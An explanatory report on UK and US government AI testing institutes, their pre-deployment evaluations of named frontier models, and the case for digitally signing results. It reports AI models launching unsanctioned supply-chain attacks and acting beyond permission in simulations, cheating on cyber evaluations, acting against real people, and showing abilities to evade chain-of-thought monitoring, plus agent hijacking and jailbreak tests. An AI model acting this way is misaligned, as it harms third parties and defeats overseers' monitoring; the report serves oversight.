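# Government AI Safety Institutes and Signed Results of Pre-Deployment Tests

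## Government AI testers, pre-deployment tests and signed claims

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a chemical weapon. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and the United States set up its own at about the same time. Both often run pre-deployment tests, which take place before a developer releases a model to the public. The two governments publish some findings as reports. Other findings appear only in the developers' own documents, and many stay secret. As far as the public record shows, neither institute has digitally signed a result. A signature would let an outsider check who issued the result and which exact model it describes.

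Whether government AI safety institutes should start signing the results of their pre-deployment tests, and what they would be signing, depends a good deal on what kind of bodies they are and what they can demand from developers.

### The two testers

The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute, for short) grew out of a taskforce first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Donelan wrote that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The government gave its reasons in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's first home. Companies were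 mostly testing their own models, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments have.

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the new name reflects a "clearer, more focused remit". By then, the staff had tested more than 30 models. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The institute now says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

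Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as recent. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

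NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mixed remit. The centre leads unclassified tests of national security risks, focusing on cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, serves as industry's main government contact for testing, and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Control has also shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre.

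Neither body can simply order a company to hand over a model. The British government once told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but even that plan aimed to strengthen a voluntary role. In October 2026, Rough's briefing for members of Parliament, *AI safety* (2026), found that the promised law on the most powerful models had still not appeared. The AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A month after Rough's briefing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of power over model access and the lack of independent verification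 of safety claims.

The practical weakness is that government testers can lose access to new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. The US centre also works through voluntary agreements, although Executive Order 14409 adds a category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold. A developer that dislikes what a tester signs about one model could therefore decline to share the next.

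### How a pre-deployment test runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's testing procedure as of 2024, and some details may have changed since. Before a model arrives, staff design the tasks and scoring rules and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. They do this partly because time is short once a release is near, and partly because fixing the method beforehand makes it harder to bias the analysis towards a convenient answer. Each company and each pre-deployment exercise gets a code name.

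The developer then gives the institute access to the model, ideally in two versions. The public version has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the "helpful-only" version lacks that training. The institute also wants to be able to switch off the surrounding safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. A model that refuses to explain a cyber attack may still be able to carry one out, and the testers want to measure that ability as well as the refusal.

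Several sorts of task follow:

- Automated question sets test knowledge and troubleshooting in a field such as biology. A second AI model grades the answers against rubrics that experts wrote, and the institute calibrates that grader against human scores.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, it must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
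- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to draw out dangerous help or break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

Scale AI recently worked with the US centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. FedScoop reported that the best models got about 67% right. Scale kept the questions private so that no model could learn them beforehand. This is sensible test design, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to check a published score.

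The UK AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing as an ideal it was still working towards. The first is light, automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results trigger a standard tier, with another week or two of more manual work, and then an elevated tier. The elevated tier takes several weeks and includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies.

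Findings go to the developer, preferably before release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that companies use them to strengthen safeguards. The company still decides whether to release the model. In a 2026 House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member complained that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before launch and that Anthropic had released them "regardless". The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

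The name on a report's cover does not establish which version of a model was tested, and that version may differ from the one released. If the developer fixes a weakness that the testers found, the public gets a slightly different model, so the more fixes a test leads to, the less closely its results match the product. The helpful-only version differs from the public one by design. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one, but it admitted that how to define "sufficiently similar" is an open scientific question.

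### Model digests and digital signatures

A model digest is a short code that identifies an exact version of an AI model. The model is stored as a set of computer files holding billions of numbers, called weights. A standard program called a hash function reads these files and produces the digest, which is 64 characters long with the common function SHA-256. The same files always produce the same digest, but changing even one number in them produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second set of files that matches a given digest. A developer can publish the digest without revealing the weights, because they cannot be recovered from it.

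The digest covers only the files that went into it. If a company keeps the weights but changes the filters that screen users' requests, the model digest stays the same while the product behaves differently. Testers who access a model over the internet never hold the files, so they must trust the developer's digest or find a technical way to confirm it.

A digital signature does a similar job for a statement. The signer's software generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a statement *m*, the software computes its digest H(*m*) and combines that with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then use a program to check *s* against *m* and the public key. The check fails if even a comma in *m* has changed, and without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce an *s* that passes.

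Suppose the UK institute signs this sentence: "Between 3 and 14 March we ran our cyber tests on the model with digest 9f3c..., and it completed seven of ten tasks." The signature proves that someone with the institute's private key signed those exact words. Readers still need a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the institute, such as an official website, and anyone who stole the private key could sign too. The signature cannot prove that the model completed seven tasks, because it would still be valid if the staff had misread their logs or the developer had connected them to the wrong model.

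Signing therefore provides a narrower benefit than the word "signed" may suggest. A developer could not quietly change seven tasks to four when quoting the result. The institute could not easily disown the sentence later, or replace it with a softer one under the same date without leaving two signed versions for people to compare.

### Who states what

A test result can be published, attributed to a named tester, or signed by that tester, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. In 2024 the UK institute published results under its own name but declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so readers could not match the scores to products. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their work with both government bodies, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration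 to improve frontier AI model security*. When a developer describes a government's findings in this way, the finding is public and has a named tester, but the reader has to take the developer's word for it. A signed result need not be public at all. The institute could give one to a developer in confidence, and the developer could show it to an insurer or a regulator, who could check it without contacting the institute.

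A tester could issue a test report, a certificate or a notice of testing. A test report states what the tester measured and how, without judging whether the product is acceptable. For example, it might state that a model completed seven of ten tasks. A certificate states that the product meets a given requirement, such as being below the permitted level of cyber capability. This presupposes that somebody has set a permitted level, and in 2024 the AI Security Institute had only begun to work out such thresholds. A notice of testing states that a given body tested a given model on given dates, but leaves out the result.

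A claim is self-asserted when a developer makes it about its own model, and third-party when it comes from a body independent of both the developer and the users. State testers are mostly third parties, but the 2026 reshuffle made the British case slightly less clear. The Cabinet Office took on both the institute and the adoption of AI across the public sector, so one department now houses a tester of these models and a large prospective customer for them.

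### "Not a regulator"

The UK institute has been consistent about what its tests are for. DSIT's founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The tests would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Three months later, in a description of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated both points, called its work a "secondary check", and added, "Feedback is provided without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". Later that year, in *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute gave a scientific reason for the same caution when it judged the field too young for independent tests to act as "certification".

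That position all but rules out a certificate of safety, signed or unsigned. It still allows a signed test report, because a signature confirms who issued the report, not how the model will behave. The no-warranty sentence is harder to reconcile with signing. A government can sign a result without warranting its accuracy, but signing encourages people to rely on the result, and the 2024 wording seems intended to discourage that.

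The founding paper also supports the other side of the argument. In it, DSIT justified the institute partly on the grounds that outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own models. An outsider who reads about a government test in a developer's document today is in much the same position. Pressure to fix this is likely to grow, since the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offered developers independent evaluation by the institute and promised details of new international standards, with checks by independent experts among the aims.

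If these bodies sign anything, the options include a full test report and a notice that testing took place. A full report would tell outsiders the most, but the institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it withholds findings that touch on company secrets or national security. A notice would reveal far less. It would also be the easiest to misuse, because a developer could publicize a signed government notice for a model that had done alarmingly well at the cyber tasks, and the public would have no way of knowing about that result.

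## Test reports the two governments have published

Both governments have published detailed results on named models, including scores, methods and long lists of caveats. They could have signed any of these documents without revealing anything more. Secrecy therefore cannot fully explain why no signed result has turned up, although it largely explains which results they published.

### The joint reports of 2024

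The first joint report, published on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The two institutes had never before shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). They tested the model on biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and checked how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the report was made public.

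NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is a summary for general readers. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies were then known, included the instructions they gave the AI grader that scored the American safeguard tests.

A month later they did the same for o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran separate tests, worked together on methods and interpretation, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. They compared o1 with four models already on the market: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and the older and newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that came with the model, mentioned the government tests but left out the results.

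The version of o1 that the testers received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. They tried it on a practice set of tasks, adjusted their prompts and the surrounding software, and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice set and then ran everything again, and the published scores come from that last run. This was sensible, since real users also learn to work around a model's quirks, but it means the scores partly reflect how much time the testers had for these adjustments.

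For the American cyber test, staff used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges from four professional-level competitions. The quickest human team had solved the easiest challenge in two minutes, while the hardest took nearly 25 hours. Each model made ten attempts at every challenge, with at most 100 messages per attempt. The testers reported two numbers:

- Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that succeeded. o1 scored 34.5%, and the upgraded Claude scored 29.8%.
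- Pass@10 is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. o1 scored 45%, and the upgraded Claude scored 35%.

A ten-point gap on Pass@10 amounts to four challenges. The testers gave each score a standard error of *s*/√(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across them. When each task is either passed or failed, *s* equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share passed. For o1, with *p* = 0.45 and *N* = 40, the standard error is about eight percentage points. For the upgraded Claude it is 7.6 points. The ranges within one standard error of each score overlap, since o1's extends down to 37% and Claude's up to nearly 43%. The case for o1 is somewhat stronger than this overlap suggests, because both models faced the same 40 challenges and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography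 that no other model did.

The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Expert reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The scale runs up to well-resourced nation states, but the institute had only two challenges at expert level and none above it.

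| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (Pass@10) | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level (Pass@10) | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (Pass@10) | UK | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice-level row has two figures for o1 because the technical report contains both. The overview of the cyber tests gives 46%, level with the best comparison model. The results chapter gives 36%, ten points below that model, and so does NIST's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Neither section explains the difference. According to the results chapter, there were 13 apprentice-level tasks. If each task counts equally, o1 could not have scored 36%, because four out of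 13 is 31% and five is 38%. One possible explanation is that somebody copied the figure from o1's apprentice-level score for finding vulnerabilities, which is also 36%.

A signature on this report would have preserved both numbers. It would, however, have helped with corrections. NIST updated its web summary on 4 February 2025, seven weeks after publishing it, without noting what had changed. Readers with a signed original could have proved what the changes were.

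The biology results were less complete because the UK institute withheld the findings from its own tests, as it had done with Claude. The US centre gave o1 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and found that it did about as well as the best comparison models. Without extra tools, o1 did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. Access to bioinformatics software improved its scores, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

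Both reports give test results but do not certify that the models are safe. The testers wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that a system was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested for a limited time and spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so the scores might understate what the model could do. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a public database of AI agents, also notes that the Claude report contains results but no statement about safety.

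The reports are weaker on identifying which model was tested. In its section on evaluated models, the o1 report describes the subject as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". But its disclaimer describes a pre-deployment version that lacked some of the public model's safeguards, and makes no claims about other versions. The report gives the exact, dated names that a customer would use to call the four comparison models, so an outsider could identify those models but not the version of o1 that was tested.

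### Pooled results and named models

A year later the UK institute took a different approach. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, pooled results from two years of evaluations without naming the models. Pooled results work well for showing how fast the field is moving, and they avoid embarrassing any one company. But nobody can use them to check a claim about a particular product, and signing them would do little to change that.

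AISI, as the institute calls itself, still named some models in a November 2025 blog post on alignment tests, which look for signs that a model might act against its users' or developers' intentions. The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5". The word "snapshot" makes it clearer than the o1 report's wording does that the tested model and the released one may differ.

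Cyber reports on named models became more frequent in 2026. In April, the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. A report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

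The institute then tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

A reader who knew only that "Claude Mythos Preview" had taken the test could correctly quote its score as either three out of ten or six out of ten. The gap may be partly due to luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. But the Cooling Tower result suggests a real improvement, and without an exact version, outsiders cannot tell which score applies to the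 model they are using. Press accounts also differ on GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts according to gentic.news and three times according to the article on the newer Mythos checkpoint. The institute may have rerun the test, or one of the articles may be wrong. A signed statement of each result would quickly resolve the discrepancy.

Some of the named results were plainly unwelcome to the developer. In September 2026 the UK institute, which relies on voluntary access to models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attempted supply-chain attacks without being asked to. These attacks slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model attempted them in 29.2% of simulations, creating fake identities and adding harmful code to imitation open-source projects, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI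 simulations*. The institute found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. No real systems were involved.

The institute has also published two findings that affect how to interpret every score above. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a separate post, it reported that letting an agent use more computing power changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. A statement that a model completed seven tasks out of ten is hard to interpret unless the tester also states the computing budget and how staff dealt with cheating, so a signed result would need to include both.

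### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which announced that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which models can practise attacks. The accompanying paper is AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Experts reviewed the security design. Unlike in The Last Ones, staff did not plant a weak route, so the models had to find their own way in.

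Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results for each model:

- GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, though the institute thought it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

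Twelve successes in 12 runs do not establish a success rate of 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Even at that rate, an attacker with a few hundred dollars would probably succeed within two attempts, so the uncertainty hardly affects the practical conclusion.

The test conditions affect it more. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public product. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it, so the test could not show whether a model would go unnoticed in a real company. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

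The institute had also set up the range incorrectly, so the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login details. In effect, they started as an intruder who already has a foothold in the network. The institute disclosed the mistake and plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can probably do more than the test showed.

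It would be safer for the institute to include the main test conditions in any claim it signs. "GPT-6.2 Astra compromised our hardest network in 12 of 12 runs" would be true, and a signature on it would be valid. But the sentence would mislead most readers unless it also mentioned the missing safeguards, the absent defenders and the extra access. If the institute signed only the headline, other people could quote it with government authority and leave out the caveats.

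The report also went further than the 2024 reports, in which the testers had avoided judging the models against any standard. The institute said that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber security, the top level of the company's risk scale. According to Thesis9, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in its system card. One criterion for the rating is whether a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. The institute compared a test result with a stated threshold and said publicly that the models met one of the criteria. This brings a test report closer to the kind of judgement found in a certificate, although the institute was, if anything, confirming a danger rather than certifying safety.

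The British authorities treated the result as usable evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away.

This may have been a pre-deployment test for only some of the models. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the company then launched it with tighter safeguards. OpenAI published its system card for that model on 17 November, two weeks before the institute's report. OpenAI's statement did not cover GPT-6 Astra, and it is unclear when the institute tested that model. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certainly already on the market when it was tested, because the institute began its series of harder ranges after April and needed five months to build this one. A single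 report can therefore mix tests from before and after release, so a signed result should give the dates for each model separately.

### American reports on Chinese models

Since the joint reports of 2024, the US centre's own published assessments have focused on Chinese models, from DeepSeek in 2025 to GLM-5.2 in 2026. In the DeepSeek assessment, which NIST announced in September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with partners.

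In the security tests, testers tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American comparison models.

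These numbers measure something different from the Zero Energy results. The American testers measured how easily someone could misuse a model with its safeguards in place, while the British testers removed the safeguards and measured what the model could do. If both governments signed their results in a common format, readers would be tempted to compare the scores directly, so the format would have to make this difference obvious.

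The UK institute has also studied Chinese models, focusing more on how far they trail the leading models. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. That same month, a joint preliminary assessment by the two governments found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

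DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the files. This makes signing much easier, because the tester can run the files on its own computers without the developer's permission, and anyone else can compute the model digest and check that it matches. A government could try out signed results on such models at low risk, but the trial would reveal little about the harder case, in which a developer lends an unreleased model under a confidential agreement.

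### What has and has not come out

No signed version of any of these results is known. The table covers the main published tests. "Name only" means the public summary gives the model's name but no exact version or digest.

| Model | Tester | Results published | Tested before or after release | Model named | Version given | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US and UK | November 2024 | Before | Yes | Release date | None known |
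| o1 | US and UK | December 2024 | Before | Yes | Release date | None known |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | US | September 2025 | After | Yes | Public version names | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK | November 2025 | Before | Yes | "Pre-release snapshot" | None known |
| Pooled models, Frontier AI Trends Report | UK | December 2025 | Not given by model | No | No | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK | April 2026, then a newer checkpoint | Unclear | Yes | Name only | None known |
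| GPT-5.5 | UK | Spring 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Name only | None known |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK | July 2026 | After | Yes | Public version names | None known |
| Kimi K3 | US and UK | July 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Name only | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK | September and December 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Name only | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK | December 2026 | Before | Yes | Name only | None known |

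For now, readers who want to know whether a report is genuine have to trust the website where they found it. NIST's pages open with a banner explaining that a padlock symbol means a safe connection to an official government site. That connection protects the file on its way to the reader, but a colleague who later receives the file by email can't use it to check that the file is genuine. The British arrangement is looser, because the institute's link to the full Zero Energy paper leads to a commercial web host's server instead of a government address. There is no reason to doubt that the paper is real, but a signature would let people check a copy wherever they found it.

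The table also makes the published record look fuller than it is. In May 2026 the US centre reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing work with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the only clear examples of full public reports on named American models are still the two it produced jointly with the UK in 2024. Even counting the assessments of Chinese models, most of the centre's work is unpublished.

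The centre has published most readily on Chinese models, where publishing carried the least risk to it. A Chinese developer whose weights are already public cannot retaliate by withholding its next model, as an American developer could. The centre's remit also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, so reports on Chinese models serve one of its stated purposes. Neither point makes the DeepSeek results wrong, but these reports are a poor guide to how the centre would handle an awkward finding about an American model.

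The UK institute has been more open about American products, though it has also published only part of its work. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The titles and summaries of AISI's blog posts up to then name five of them: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models in the alignment study. Some posts and papers may name others in the text, but by this rough count, at most about one in six tested models had a prominent public result under its name.

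The published tests are unlikely to be representative of the rest. Several of the 2026 cyber reports described a first, such as the first model to complete The Last Ones or to solve Zero Energy, and a model that did nothing new makes a less interesting post. That would make the published results more alarming than the average. Withholding results has the opposite effect. The institute withheld its biology findings on both models in 2024, and the most dangerous results are presumably the hardest to publish. Outsiders don't know how many tests took place or on which models, so they cannot tell which effect is larger.

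The published reports show that a government tester can name the model it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with the UK institute after it published results on their models, including unfavorable ones. A government tester that wanted to sign a test report would already have most of the text.

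## Developers' own accounts of government tests

When a government tester does not publish its findings, the developer decides what the public learns about them, usually through the model's system card. OpenAI's o1 card left out the government results, but the later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has two sections on the UK institute's findings, including some unflattering ones. One developer's card cannot show what is normal across the industry. However, the institute also published its own account of part of the same work, so readers can compare the two.

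### The GPT-6 Astra card

The first of the two sections covers alignment. Models had recently attacked real open-source projects during cyber tests, and the institute built a new evaluation to see whether Astra would do the same. It gave Astra a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the computer systems, so nothing Astra did could reach a real target.

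Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). It also frequently considered that the environment might be fake. The results are much weaker evidence about real-world behavior if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are simulated. The institute was still running experiments on this when the card came out. In separate tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

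The second section is about how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The institute compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The problem length at which it succeeded half the time was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6.
- When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48%.
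- On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring that relies on them.

The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It had not tested whether Astra does so, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model works as an agent. The card includes both limitations.

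OpenAI attributes the findings in these sections to the institute throughout, but does not put them in quotation marks or say who wrote the text. The caveats are detailed and sometimes awkward for OpenAI, which suggests that the institute supplied much of the text or at least approved it, though readers cannot confirm this from the card.

The card also does not say which version of Astra the institute tested; it just says "Astra". It is more precise about some private testers. Apollo Research had a "near-final, representative version" for three days, and SecureBio had both a pre-release version and a helpful-only version.

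### Where the two accounts differ

The institute published its own account 25 days after the card. Like the card, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested Astra before release and that the model carried out a range of attacks nobody had asked for.

The most important difference is that the card's section on the test omits AISI's finding that Astra made these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The card's opening summary says that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI had evidence for this from one of its own tests, in which it planted tempting targets near a very difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The two tests measure different things, and a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. But someone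 who read only the card would not know that a government tester had ranked the two models in the opposite order.

OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it published the card, but it revised the card three times that month, the last time a day after the institute's post. That revision added an appendix on a new product but did not add the comparison to the section on supply-chain attacks. To OpenAI's credit, the card has a dated log of its changes, which NIST did not provide when it updated its summary of the o1 tests.

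The card's section on the test also omits AISI's explanation that it had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. This omission makes Astra look worse, because readers could easily assume that the released product would behave the same way. I would not read the differences as a consistent attempt to flatter the model.

The card's headline figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs) is also lower than the institute's, which Constantin reported as 29.2%. If both figures come from about 500 runs each, the gap is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error on the card's figure is about 1.5 percentage points. The institute may have added runs, changed the instructions, counted a wider range of actions as attacks, or tested another version of the model.

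The card contains no result from the UK's AISI on Astra's hacking ability, although OpenAI rated the model "Critical" in that area. OpenAI relied on Irregular, a private security lab, for outside evidence. The card also appears not to mention any test by the US centre. AISI published its cyber results for Astra on 1 December, three months after the card. It may have run those tests after the release, in which case OpenAI had no results to omit. A reader of the card alone could not tell whether a government cyber test had not happened, had not finished, or had gone badly.

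Developers can also be selective about whom they name. During a 2026 UK cyber test with live internet access, AI agents took what AISI's *Incident Report* called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI wrote that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from "another lab", which it did not name. AISI's follow-up post names Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

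### The September 2025 statements

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a statement about their work with the two government bodies. Whittaker dated both statements to 6 October, but OpenAI's is dated 12 September, and the UK institute was referring readers to both on 13 September.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block their use. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which plants malicious instructions in material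 that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The centre used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked but attacked the released version, so this was not strictly a pre-deployment test.

The British work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute tried to get round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tested them again.

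The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. One group of flaws let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI also paraphrased the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

The companies did most of the disclosing. AISI said it was pleased that they had shared what they learned and sent readers to their websites, and NIST also sent readers there for details of the security improvements. The close timing suggests that the companies and agencies had coordinated their announcements. Waiting until a flaw is fixed before describing it is sensible, since an earlier announcement would help attackers, but it also means that the public mostly hears about flaws that have been fixed. OpenAI did not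 say how many of the dozen or more reports it had fully resolved.

### Why silence is hard to read

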